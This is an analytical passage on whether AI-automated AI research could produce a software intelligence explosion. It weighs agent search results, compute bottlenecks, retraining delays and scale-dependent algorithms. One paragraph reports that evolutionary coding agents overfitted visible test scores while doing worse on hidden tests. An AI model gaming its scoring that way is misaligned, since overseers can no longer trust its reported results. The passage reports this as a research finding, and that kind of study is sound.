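Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system made an important piece of code for training Gemini, its main language model, 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the code took up only about 5% of training time, so by Amdahl's law, no speedup of that code could save more than that. The system also sped up FlashAttention, a widely used piece of transformer code, by up to 32.5%, and found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing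 resources.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips. The system also found better rules for managing cache memory in two days, work that had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. Gains of that size are probably easier to find in code that specialists haven't spent years optimizing.

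In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a simpler system in which one agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. Critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered older automated methods. Karpathy called neural architecture search "totally useless by comparison", because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can look things up online.

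Other teams soon ran similar searches. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes nine agents working on Karpathy's task. Prime Intellect had Codex and Claude Code work on the optimizer track of the NanoGPT speedrun, which allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings.

| What the system searched | Trials | Score | Gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code for one part of Gemini's training | Thousands (typical for the system) | Running time | 23% faster code, 1% less training time | Google DeepMind |
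| Training code for a small language model | 700 | Loss on unseen text | 20 changes kept, 11% faster training on a larger model | Kahn |
| The same kind of training code, with nine agents | 75 | Loss on unseen text | 7 changes kept | *AutoScientists* |
| Optimizer, training schedule and starting values | About 10,000 | Training steps needed to reach a target loss | 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990 | Prime Intellect |

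These searches did better than chance. If every experiment were an independent draw, 700 experiments would beat the best result so far about six times and 75 would do so about four times, whatever the distribution. The actual counts were 20 and seven. Some of the extra improvements may be noise, but most of the difference probably comes from building on the best version so far. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) describes agent research as a search through combinations in which the agent chooses each experiment after seeing earlier results.

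Returns still fell quickly. In the nine-agent search, the first improvement halved the amount of text processed per training step and lowered the loss almost twice as much as the next two improvements combined. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compared nine search methods, some of which used language models, on a similar task. None made meaningful progress after about 300 five-minute trials. The language models proposing the changes were fairly small, so stronger ones might have kept making progress for longer.

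### What the agents changed

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of 100 search steps each, using four systems similar to AlphaEvolve on mathematics and competitive programming problems. The most common edit was adjusting a numerical setting. Changes to a program's structure were rarer but more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

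The winning program was typically only four to six edits away from the starting program, so most of the 100 steps went into branches that contributed nothing to it. Some gains were also specific to the scoring program. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programming solutions on hidden tests, they found that two of the four systems had overfitted the visible tests on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, a system improved its visible score but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests.

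None of those tasks involved training a language model, but the Prime Intellect agents behaved similarly. They kept adding components and rarely checked whether the old ones still helped. When the company had them remove components one at a time and retune some settings, the best recipe improved by about 20 steps, a third of its final lead over the human record. This took only about 5% of the runs.

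The agents were much weaker at finding new methods. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new in one round, the agents failed to improve on the baseline. In the other rounds, they depended on methods that people were publishing for the same competition. One of these, Contra-Muon, became part of both agents' final recipes, but Claude found it only because a restart led it to check for new submissions. Roberta Raileanu of Google DeepMind described the same pattern in a talk summarised in Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026). She said agents are good at varying and combining known methods and improve quickly at first, but then level off while human experts keep improving.

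This fits the theory of recombination. Twenty parts can be combined in about a million ways, and one new part adds another million. A search that has already found most of the good combinations gains more from a new part than from more trials with the old parts. The evidence is limited, though, because these agents used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier and people intervened about 100 times in the Prime Intellect experiment. The company regards its result as closer to a lower bound on what such agents can do.

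### Search costs in a forecast

The cost of search limits how fast efficiency grows, and this limit eases as trials become cheaper. It doesn't cap the total gain as long as new parts keep arriving. Suppose r is 0.7 when research input is the number of trials. If a laboratory doubles its number of trials every year, efficiency grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year in the long run. If the cost of a trial also halves every year, the number of trials quadruples annually and efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.6 a year.

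A one-off saving speeds up progress temporarily, after which it returns to its old rate. If early stopping cuts the compute needed for each trial by a factor of 20, and the number of trials would otherwise double every year, the laboratory eventually gets about four years ahead of where it would have been. The lead is smaller if stopping early causes the laboratory to reject good changes or accept bad ones.

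A fall in the compute needed per trial can also inflate estimates of r, just as leaving out data spending does. In the example where efficiency grows 2.6× a year, an analyst who counts only the compute budget, which doubles each year, gets an r of about 1.4, while one who counts trials gets 0.7. Only the higher figure is above the threshold for a software intelligence explosion. A forecaster who uses it has to assume that the compute needed per trial will keep falling at the same rate, even if the total compute for running trials stops growing.

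## Computing power and time for experiments

The compute available for experiments has grown throughout the period in which algorithmic progress has been measured, so there is no direct evidence of what happens when it stops growing. Some of the oldest indirect evidence comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who pointed out in 2013 that algorithms in several fields of computing had improved about as fast as the hardware that ran them. It is not obvious why the rates should be similar, since huge companies develop chips in closely coordinated projects, while Hanson described algorithm design as the work of many small groups who watch and copy each other.

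Much of the evidence came from Grace, who found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50–100% as large as gains from better hardware.

| Field | Improvement | Part played by hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 50 Elo points a year over four decades | About half, from very noisy estimates |
| Go | About one rank a year over three decades | About half |
| Physics simulations | Varies | About half |
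| Factoring large numbers | Record grew by 5.5 digits a year over two decades | Unclear, but computing power grew 10,000-fold |
| Mixed integer programming (optimization with whole-number choices) | Some programs doubled in speed each year | None, since all versions ran on modern hardware |

The match is only approximate. The physics and integer programming cases drew attention because they progressed quickly. In an even more striking case, a production-planning problem became 43 million times faster to solve over 15 years. Processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms a factor of 43,000, so algorithms account for about 60% of the doublings in speed.

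Hanson's preferred explanation was that there are always plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but limited hardware makes most of them hard to explore. As hardware improves, people can try more ideas, and some of them work. On this view, algorithmic progress would slow whenever hardware progress did. Hanson predicted that algorithms that work one step at a time would soon improve more slowly, because single processors had nearly stopped getting faster. Algorithms that spread work over many processors would keep improving at the same rate.

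The coincidence has continued in AI. According to Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest algorithmic progress of the software fields Epoch has studied, each at about 3–4× a year. This fits Hanson's explanation but doesn't prove it, because the same investment boom also pays for more researchers, who could account for the faster progress.

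The effect of limited computing power also depends on where improvements come from. Some are theoretical insights that people can use immediately on existing machines, and these would continue even if the supply of chips stopped growing. Other insights help only once hardware is large enough, which the next section covers. The rest come from experiments, where researchers have to test the reasonable options to find the best one. Only this last source depends directly on computing power for experiments, so the constraint slows progress more if many improvements come from experiments, and less if researchers can manage with fewer tests.

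### A formula with two inputs

Economists have a standard formula for how far one input can replace another:

Y = (α·K^ρ + (1 − α)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of research, K is experiment compute and L is research labour by people or AI systems. All three equal 1 today. The weight α sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. Many economists instead quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is 0, σ is 1 and the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function from the discussion of checkable work, K^α · L^(1−α).

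If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements and there is a maximum speed. As L grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, and with K still at 1 the formula approaches α^(1/ρ). For α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, the limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this calculation to show what different values of ρ would mean for AI research. The table also gives the speedups for finite amounts of labour.

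| ρ | σ | 10× labour | 1,000× labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2× | 32× | No maximum |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0× | 18× | 1,024× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 5.7× |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3× | 3.8× | 4× |
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |

With ten times the labour, the speedup is between 1.8× and 3.2× in every row. Early experience with AI research assistants will therefore provide little evidence about ρ, even though ρ determines whether research can eventually go twice as fast or a thousand times as fast.

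The maximum depends heavily on α, which Forethought treats as less important and sets to 0.5. If α is two-thirds, the maximum falls from 32× to about 8× at ρ = −0.2, and from 1,024× to about 58× at ρ = −0.1. Two rough pieces of evidence favour the higher weight. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses two-thirds, which is compute's estimated share of research spending. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team, who guessed that the program would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". That guess implies an α of about 0.7 in the Cobb–Douglas case.

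The formula's results also depend on the date at which the two inputs are assumed to be in balance, with both equal to 1. Since 2012, experiment compute has grown roughly 100-million-fold and research labour perhaps 3,000-fold. If ρ is −0.5 and the inputs were in balance in 2012 instead of today, labour would now be much scarcer than compute, and 1,000 times more labour would speed up research about 730×, not 3.8×. The maximum speeds in the table assume that the inputs are in balance today, which nobody has shown.

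### How compute changes the threshold for an explosion

If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research labour grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, A, while K stays constant. In the Cobb–Douglas case with α at two-thirds, research input grows only as A^(1/3). An explosion then requires λ/3 to exceed β, so the returns to research, r, must be above 3 instead of above 1.

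Ho and Whitfill make the same adjustment by dividing their estimates of r by three. This lowers their central values from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6. Even the top of the interval for language models falls from 3.2 to about 1.07, only just above the threshold. By their OpenAI figures, compute also accounted for about three-quarters of the growth in research input between late 2022 and 2025.

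With σ below 1, the condition is stricter still, and an explosion would need a negative β, meaning that each advance made the next percentage gain easier. A fixed human staff would then eventually cause an explosion without any help from AI, which few people expect. Tadepalli's simulations leave out the dependence on experiment compute, so their probabilities of an explosion apply only if compute for experiments does not limit progress.

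### What AI companies' spending shows

Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale made the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from PitchBook, a business database, and wages from financial statements, job postings and salary websites. They used the rental rates of the chips each company probably had at the time as the price of compute.

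Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. If compute gets cheaper relative to staff, a company minimizing the cost of its research will use more compute per employee, and the shift will be larger if compute is a good substitute for people. σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute.

Whitfill and Wu made this estimate in two ways. The baseline measures research compute in FLOP. The alternative counts "frontier experiments", calculated as research compute divided by the compute of the company's training runs. If a useful experiment has to be close in size to the models a company is building, a growing stock of chips may not allow more experiments.

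The baseline gave a σ of 2.58, which means compute and labour are easy to substitute for each other. The alternative gave −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

The same history can support both answers, as a made-up example shows. Suppose wages stay constant, the price of a FLOP falls tenfold, and a company responds by using 100 times as much research compute per employee. If compute is measured in FLOPs, σ is 2, because a tenfold fall in price led to a hundredfold rise in use. But suppose the company's training runs also grew 1,000-fold. A frontier experiment then costs 100 times as much as before, and the company runs a tenth as many per employee, so σ is only 0.5 when compute is measured in frontier experiments.

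The contrast survived most of their checks:

| Data | σ, counting compute | σ, counting frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

In the last row, even the baseline estimate is slightly below 1, though it is too imprecise to distinguish from 1. The choice of compute prices can therefore move the baseline estimate across 1, the most important threshold.

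One statistical reason to prefer the second version is that adding the size of training runs to the regression completely changed the baseline estimate, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input. However, the second version uses the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The assumption makes the number of frontier experiments the same for every company and year, so an estimate near zero is weak evidence that labour and experiments are complements.

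### How much compute past innovations took

Another approach is to look at how much computing power researchers used to make past discoveries. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open models with unusually detailed documentation. For each, he added up the FLOP used in the original paper's experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware.

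Many of the totals are small by current standards. The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4×10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently, so a few steps are enough to show that they work. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's memory over many chips, ran on a cluster roughly 600 times as fast as the transformer team's machine.

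Barnett then calculated which innovations various limits would have blocked. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have blocked about half of them, as would a cap on hardware equal to eight H100 chips. He concluded that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Losing half the innovations could still slow progress considerably. If each had contributed the same number of doublings, progress of 3× a year would have fallen to about 1.7×, and the total gain over five years would have been about 16× instead of 240×. The real effect could be larger or smaller, since Barnett did not measure how much each innovation contributed.

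The totals also leave out failed attempts, which papers rarely report, and much of the later work that confirmed the methods in larger models. An idea that took little compute to discover may therefore have needed a great deal to confirm. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully, so some of the blocked innovations might have appeared anyway in smaller experiments. The catalogue also covers only published pretraining methods.

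Among innovations that used a meaningful amount of compute, the total compute used grew 2.5× a year, well above the 1.3× a year improvement in computing per dollar. If this growth continued until 2028, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP, and compute caps that seemed generous in the past would start to limit experiments. It is unclear why compute use grew: researchers may have needed larger experiments because the easy ideas had already been found, or they may have used more compute because it was available.

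### Whether smaller experiments are enough

Epoch AI considers a software intelligence explosion unlikely by default because it expects compute to limit it. Besides the matching growth rates, it cites a σ of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and, with equal weights, a maximum speedup of about 6×. It also notes that software libraries and coding tools had already automated much of the programming in research without a dramatic acceleration. Epoch AI regards all this evidence as low quality and does not rule out an explosion.

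The argument from past automation is the least persuasive. Amdahl's law already predicts a modest speedup from automating part of a job, so past experience is a poor guide to what would happen if AI did all the research.

Forethought objects that the manufacturing figure comes from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to find easier substitution. A factory that suddenly gains workers cannot use them well with its existing machines, but over time it can adopt methods that suit its larger workforce. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks, which would soon bring ρ close to 0. That would remove the maximum speed, but it would not be enough for an explosion if Ho and Whitfill are right that r then has to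 exceed 3.

Better researchers may also matter more than additional ones. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every employee were as good as the best one. If so, improving staff within the human range would already reach the maximum speedup possible at ρ = −0.4, and superhuman ability or greater numbers could add nothing. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they give some reason to doubt that the manufacturing figure applies to AI research.

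Forethought's most important reply is that research needs experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability. Both inputs then grow during an explosion, even with a fixed stock of chips. Sceptics can answer that useful experiments must use models near the frontier. Better algorithms also make the largest models more capable, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

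The disagreement is partly about how fast experiments have to grow. Suppose that whenever efficiency doubles, the effective compute of a useful experiment has to rise by a factor of 2^k. Research input then grows as A^(1 − 2k/3), using the same two-thirds weight on experiments:

| How experiments must grow | k | r needed for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | Above 1 |
| Half as many doublings as efficiency | 0.5 | Above 1.5 |
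| In step with the frontier | 1 | Above 3 |

Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, also identifies whether improvements transfer from small models to large ones as a crux of the debate. Forecasters who use this table should start from an r with no discount for fixed hardware, unlike Forethought's range of 0.5 to 2, which already includes one.

There is some evidence that small experiments can help predict how larger models will perform. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But predicting how well one training recipe will do at a larger size is easier than predicting which of two recipes will do better, because the difference in their performance may be smaller than the error in either prediction.

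Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade. Forethought also argues that algorithmic progress should have slowed if these experiments were essential, and sees no sign that it did. This is a good argument against the strictest form of the constraint but a weaker one against milder forms, since companies hired many more researchers over the same period and the measured rates of progress are too uncertain to exclude a moderate slowdown.

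Abundant labour could also get more from each experiment. AI systems could find bugs before a run starts, choose tests more carefully, analyse every result in depth and stop a run as soon as its outcome is clear. Sceptics reply that savings such as early stopping run out, so they speed up progress only for a while.

Researchers could instead turn to work that uses little compute, such as prompting or building scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. Forethought argues that a bottleneck would prevent an explosion only if it blocked every route to better AI. But any route left open would also have to allow enough progress. Scaffolding can bring out more of what a model can do, but nobody has shown that it could provide many successive doublings without a better underlying model.

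Forethought finds a maximum speedup below 10× implausible and one below 30× fairly implausible, so it puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. It bases that judgement on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, and a sceptic could accept a lower maximum. Overall, it estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. Epoch AI also calls such an outcome unlikely, so their forecasts differ less than their arguments do.

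Better data could narrow the range. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover, which would avoid the selection bias in company records. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* recommends that companies publish how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI systems. By its calculation, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. The estimated gain per point since coding agents arrived is about 9%, and a shortage of experiment compute could lower it as AI systems take over more of the other work.

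### Waiting for results

Even with plenty of chips, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish. The idea-production equation leaves out this delay, so, as Ho and Whitfill point out, it implies that enough researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes. Suppose a typical cycle takes two days of thinking and five days of running an experiment. If AI does the thinking 100 times as fast, it takes about half an hour, but the cycle still lasts just over five days, a speedup of only 1.4×.

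Running experiments in parallel saves time when they don't depend on each other. When they do, a laboratory can still save time by running every experiment it might need at once. If three experiments form a sequence and each has two possible outcomes, it can run the first, both possible second experiments and all four possible third ones at the same time. This takes a third of the time but requires seven experiments instead of three. A sequence of ten would require 1,023, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips quickly runs out of computing power as sequences get longer.

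Full training runs involve the longest waits. Epoch AI examined 38 of the largest language models since 2020 and found that training time grew about 1.4× a year. A long run performs more computation, but it commits the developer to the methods and chips available at the start. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date, and methods and chips together improve at a continuous rate g. A run that lasts d years has to start d years before that date, so its effective compute is proportional to:

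d · e^(−g·d)

For a training run that must end by a fixed date, the best length in years is d = 1/g, where g is the combined continuous growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and computing per dollar. If efficiency improves 3× a year and computing per dollar 1.35×, g is 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40 and the best length is about 0.71 years. This matches Epoch AI's estimate of 8.6 months (interval 6.1 to 14.2 months). On the trend Epoch AI measured, training runs would reach that length around May 2027, with a plausible range of August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so developers would then need to add chips faster to keep the same pace.

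The limit on the length of a training run is shorter if developers can't add or replace chips during the run, because a long run then also can't use the hardware they buy later. Epoch AI's *The longest training run* estimated the limit at under three months in that case.

The formula also implies that training runs would probably get shorter in an explosion. If efficiency doubled every month, g would be about 8.6 and the best length for a run would be about six weeks. Anyone who started a longer run would soon fall behind a competitor who waited for better methods.

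Developers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. In Forethought's example, a 30× gain could cut a run to a third of its length and still leave 10× for a more capable model. Developers can also put more chips on one run if they have spare chips and can divide the work efficiently among them. Or they can overlap runs. If each run takes three months and uses a third of the chips, a new model can finish every month. But each model gets a third of the compute it would have had with all the chips, and a new idea still takes three months to reach a finished model.

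Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much delay would remain. In its central case, efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, which corresponds to an r of 1.25 when λ is 1. With retraining, developers also have to halve the length of training runs, which takes one more doubling of efficiency. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration is about 20% slower. Retraining has a much larger effect if the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of efficiency, because it then takes two doublings instead of one.

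Forethought's simulations gave longer delays. They start when AI has just automated all AI research and efficiency would double in about a month. The table shows how many months pass before capabilities become infinite in the model. Other limits would stop real systems before that point.

| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
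| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the process two to three and a half times as long in these simulations because they begin with training runs that are long for such rapid progress. In the 20% estimate, developers have already been shortening their runs as research sped up. The delay therefore depends on how suddenly AI automates research. A gradual transition would probably leave runs close to the six weeks that the earlier formula gives, between the two cases in the table.

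Developers can apply better prompting, scaffolding and more efficient ways of running a model almost immediately, without a new training run. Forethought's simulations leave out these improvements, but also assume that training runs can keep getting shorter. If each run took at least two weeks, for example, a developer that ran them one after another could complete at most 26 generations of models a year, however fast its AI researchers were.

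## Methods that depend on the scale of training and on the chips

A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments a developer can run, and it may also reduce the gain from each new method. Some methods save little compute in a small training run but a great deal in a large one, so developers get their full benefit only as training runs grow. Others leave the number of operations unchanged but allow a particular kind of chip to perform them faster. Estimates of algorithmic progress often include both kinds of gain, so a forecast that assumes fixed hardware has to discount them.

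### How the gain from transformers grows with scale

The main evidence on scale comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, who first published *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* in November 2025. They trained LSTMs and modern transformers of several sizes, none above 29 million parameters, on the same web text. They then compared how much compute each design needed to reach the same loss. To match a transformer trained with about 10^15 FLOP, an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much. At 3×10^16 FLOP, the gain was 26×. (A later revision, which is the source of the 7.9× total for combined changes, puts these two gains at 7.9× and 29×.)

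The gain grows because the two designs improve with compute at different rates. For each design, the team fitted a curve of this form:

L − E = a · C^(−p)

In the fitted curves, the loss above an irreducible level E falls as C^(−p), where C is training compute. The team set E at 1.9, and p is about 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match the loss of a transformer trained with C FLOP, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The efficiency gain is the LSTM's compute divided by C, so it grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4× for each tenfold increase in training compute. Extended far beyond the experiments, the curves give a gain of about 540× at 10^20 FLOP and 8,000× at 10^23.

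The other strongly scale-dependent change was the correction to the balance between model size and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times the compute should use about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as many tokens. Hoffmann's team later showed that both should grow by roughly 3.2 times. The old rule did little harm in small runs, but its error grew with scale. Gundlach's team used Hoffmann's scaling law to derive a formula for the gain from the correction, which gives only 1.2× at 10^20 FLOP, 3.4× at 10^22 and 9.4× at 2×10^23.

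Most other changes gave small efficiency gains. Newer activation functions (the formulas a network applies between its layers) gave about 1.17×, a better way of encoding word order gave 1.44×, and new learning-rate schedules gave less than 1.05×. The Adam optimizer was about 1.9× as efficient as its predecessor. When the team reversed four post-2017 changes together, the modern transformer was only 1.33× as efficient as the old one, although multiplying the separate gains would give 3.4×. The team also found that papers proposing a method usually report a larger gain from it than later papers do, so adding up published claims would exaggerate progress.

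The original version of the paper combined these results into an estimate for 2×10^23 FLOP, which it took as the level of leading models in 2025:

| Change | Efficiency gain over an LSTM | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to the original transformer | 846× | 9.7 |
| Better balance of parameters and data | Almost 10× | 3.3 |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | About 2.5× | 1.3 |
| Total | 21,400× | 14.4 |

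The two scale-dependent changes account for 91% of the doublings. If that is right, most of the measured progress in pretraining came from a few ideas, and developers gained the benefit over several years by building larger models.

### The weakness of the extrapolation

The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so an estimate for 10^23 FLOP extends the curve more than a million-fold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho calls this kind of extrapolation heroic and points out that the strength of scale dependence might change with scale.

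Small errors in the exponents have large effects over such a distance. The revised paper estimates a total gain of 3,360× up to 2023, down from 6,930× in the first version. That estimate ranges from 485× to 35,860× if the gap between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger than measured and the curves still match the data at 10^16 FLOP.

The statistical fit is tight, so most of the uncertainty comes from how well the team tuned each design. Researchers have spent years learning to train large transformers but have rarely tried to train large LSTMs. When Gundlach's team switched off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, one LSTM's loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9. Similar improvements could narrow the gap with transformers, especially if they helped large LSTMs more than small ones.

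The gain from rebalancing is also doubtful, because the calculation uses the constants that Hoffmann's team originally published, which fit the team's data poorly. Using the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted roughly halves the gain at 2×10^23 FLOP.

In other ways, the paper may understate how much progress depends on scale. It counts mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only some of a model's parameters for each token, as a constant 2× gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that estimates a 7× gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates 20× at only 10^20. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

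Reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, because a model needs some successes to learn from. Suppose a developer gives a model 16 attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the model solves fewer than 2% of the problems and learns almost nothing. If the chance is one in five, it solves 97%. A training method that would waste compute on a small base model can therefore be useful on a larger one. Nobody has measured how this gain changes with compute, and Forethought regards the evidence as suggestive.

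The direction of these findings is more reliable than their size. The transformer's advantage clearly grew within the experiments, and Josephson's team reached a similar conclusion from the literature. The team estimates that methods needing a lot of compute supplied perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain, but this figure relies mainly on published results because the team tested methods only on a 165-million-parameter model.

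### What remains when compute stops growing

Scale-dependent methods make the measured rate of progress depend on the starting point of the comparison. Suppose a developer trains larger transformers every year but changes nothing else about them. Efficiency would rise by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, according to Gundlach's team, but would not rise relative to the previous year's transformers.

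This is a problem for estimates of r, the returns to research. If larger training runs produced part of the growth in efficiency, analysts who compare that growth only with the growth in research input credit researchers with gains that more research alone would not have produced. Those gains would hardly grow in a software intelligence explosion, because the stock of chips hardly grows.

Forethought uses figures from the first version of the MIT paper to illustrate how large the error could be. With growing compute, efficiency rose 21,400× between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, it rose 155×, doubling about every 13 months. For the same growth in research input, the slower rate would halve r. Almost all of the 155× comes from the switch to transformers, and without it, progress at that scale would be very slow.

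Ho agrees that existing estimates of r attribute too much progress to research effort, which makes r too high. But many of them also assume progress of 3× a year, and using Ho's best guess of 10× would raise r. Given both corrections, Ho considers an explosion less likely than before but does not rule it out. Gains from better data may also avoid the problem, if they depend less on the size of training runs.

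Davidson accepts that scale-dependent methods should lower r but argues the correction is probably small. An AI company probably compares a new model with its own methods from a few months or a year earlier, rather than with LSTMs. Those methods already include the transformer, so the transformer's growing benefit cancels out. Only the newest methods can inflate the result, and only by the growth in compute since the last comparison.

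In Davidson's made-up example of a company that triples its training compute in a year, the gain is a little over 3× at the new scale but 2.5× at the old one. Measured in doublings, the gain is about a quarter smaller at the old scale (1.32 instead of 1.74), which lowers r by the same proportion. An r of 2 would drop to about 1.5, still above the threshold for an explosion, but an r of 1.2 would drop to 0.9, below it. Most published estimates of r are close to 1, so even a correction of this size could change the forecast.

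The example may overstate the correction, however. A gain that rises from 2.5× to 3.3× when compute triples grows as C^0.26. That exponent is two-thirds of the one for the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and most years bring no change as large as that switch. Measuring more often would also reduce the correction. If the company compared its methods every three months and new ones arrived at an even pace, growing compute would inflate the year's measured gain by about 7% instead of 33%.

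Running new methods at the old scale doesn't measure how much larger runs help researchers find those methods. At today's scale, even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM, but in a small run, careful tuning of the LSTM could hide the difference. Forethought suggests that each new level of compute makes a new set of methods worth finding. If so, progress should slow once compute stops growing and researchers have searched the current set. But the set that becomes available at some future scale could be much richer than earlier ones, so an explosion that began after another large increase in compute might have more improvements available to it. We can't tell from past data which of these effects will be larger.

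AI companies could settle much of the dispute about measurement by publishing the gain from each year's methods at both the new scale and the previous year's, as Davidson asks them to. A company needs two scaling curves to do this, one for its old methods and one for its new methods, and it probably has both already. To estimate r from the results, forecasters would also need to know how much the company's staff and experiment compute grew over the same period. The pretraining losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 are a start, since companies rarely share such data, as Kaplan notes. But a list of losses by date can't separate the effect of better methods from that of larger runs.

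### How much of a chip's speed a training run uses

Some methods depend on both scale and chips. Multi-query attention, for example, reduces the data a transformer has to keep in memory about earlier tokens. Josephson notes that researchers first tested it in 2019 on small models, which had memory to spare, so its benefits weren't obvious. It became important as models grew. The number of FLOP is a poor measure of a method like this, because the method mainly affects how quickly a chip can do the work.

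The time a training run takes is:

time = FLOP / (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Peak speed is the number of operations per second a chip could perform if it were never idle, and utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves. Suppose a training run needs 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. The run would take 29 days at 40% utilisation, 14.5 days at 80%, and 11.6 days at 100%, the maximum. A developer that starts at 40% can therefore speed up training by at most 2.5× by raising utilisation.

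Chips fall short of their peak speed largely because they wait for data. Suppose a chip can perform 2×10^15 operations a second and move 8×10^12 bytes a second to or from its main memory. To reach its peak speed, it has to perform 250 operations for every byte it moves. Multiplying two large matrices can meet that requirement because the chip uses each number many times. When the chip adds two long lists of 16-bit numbers, it runs at less than 0.1% of its peak speed, because each addition moves six bytes, two for each input and two for the result.

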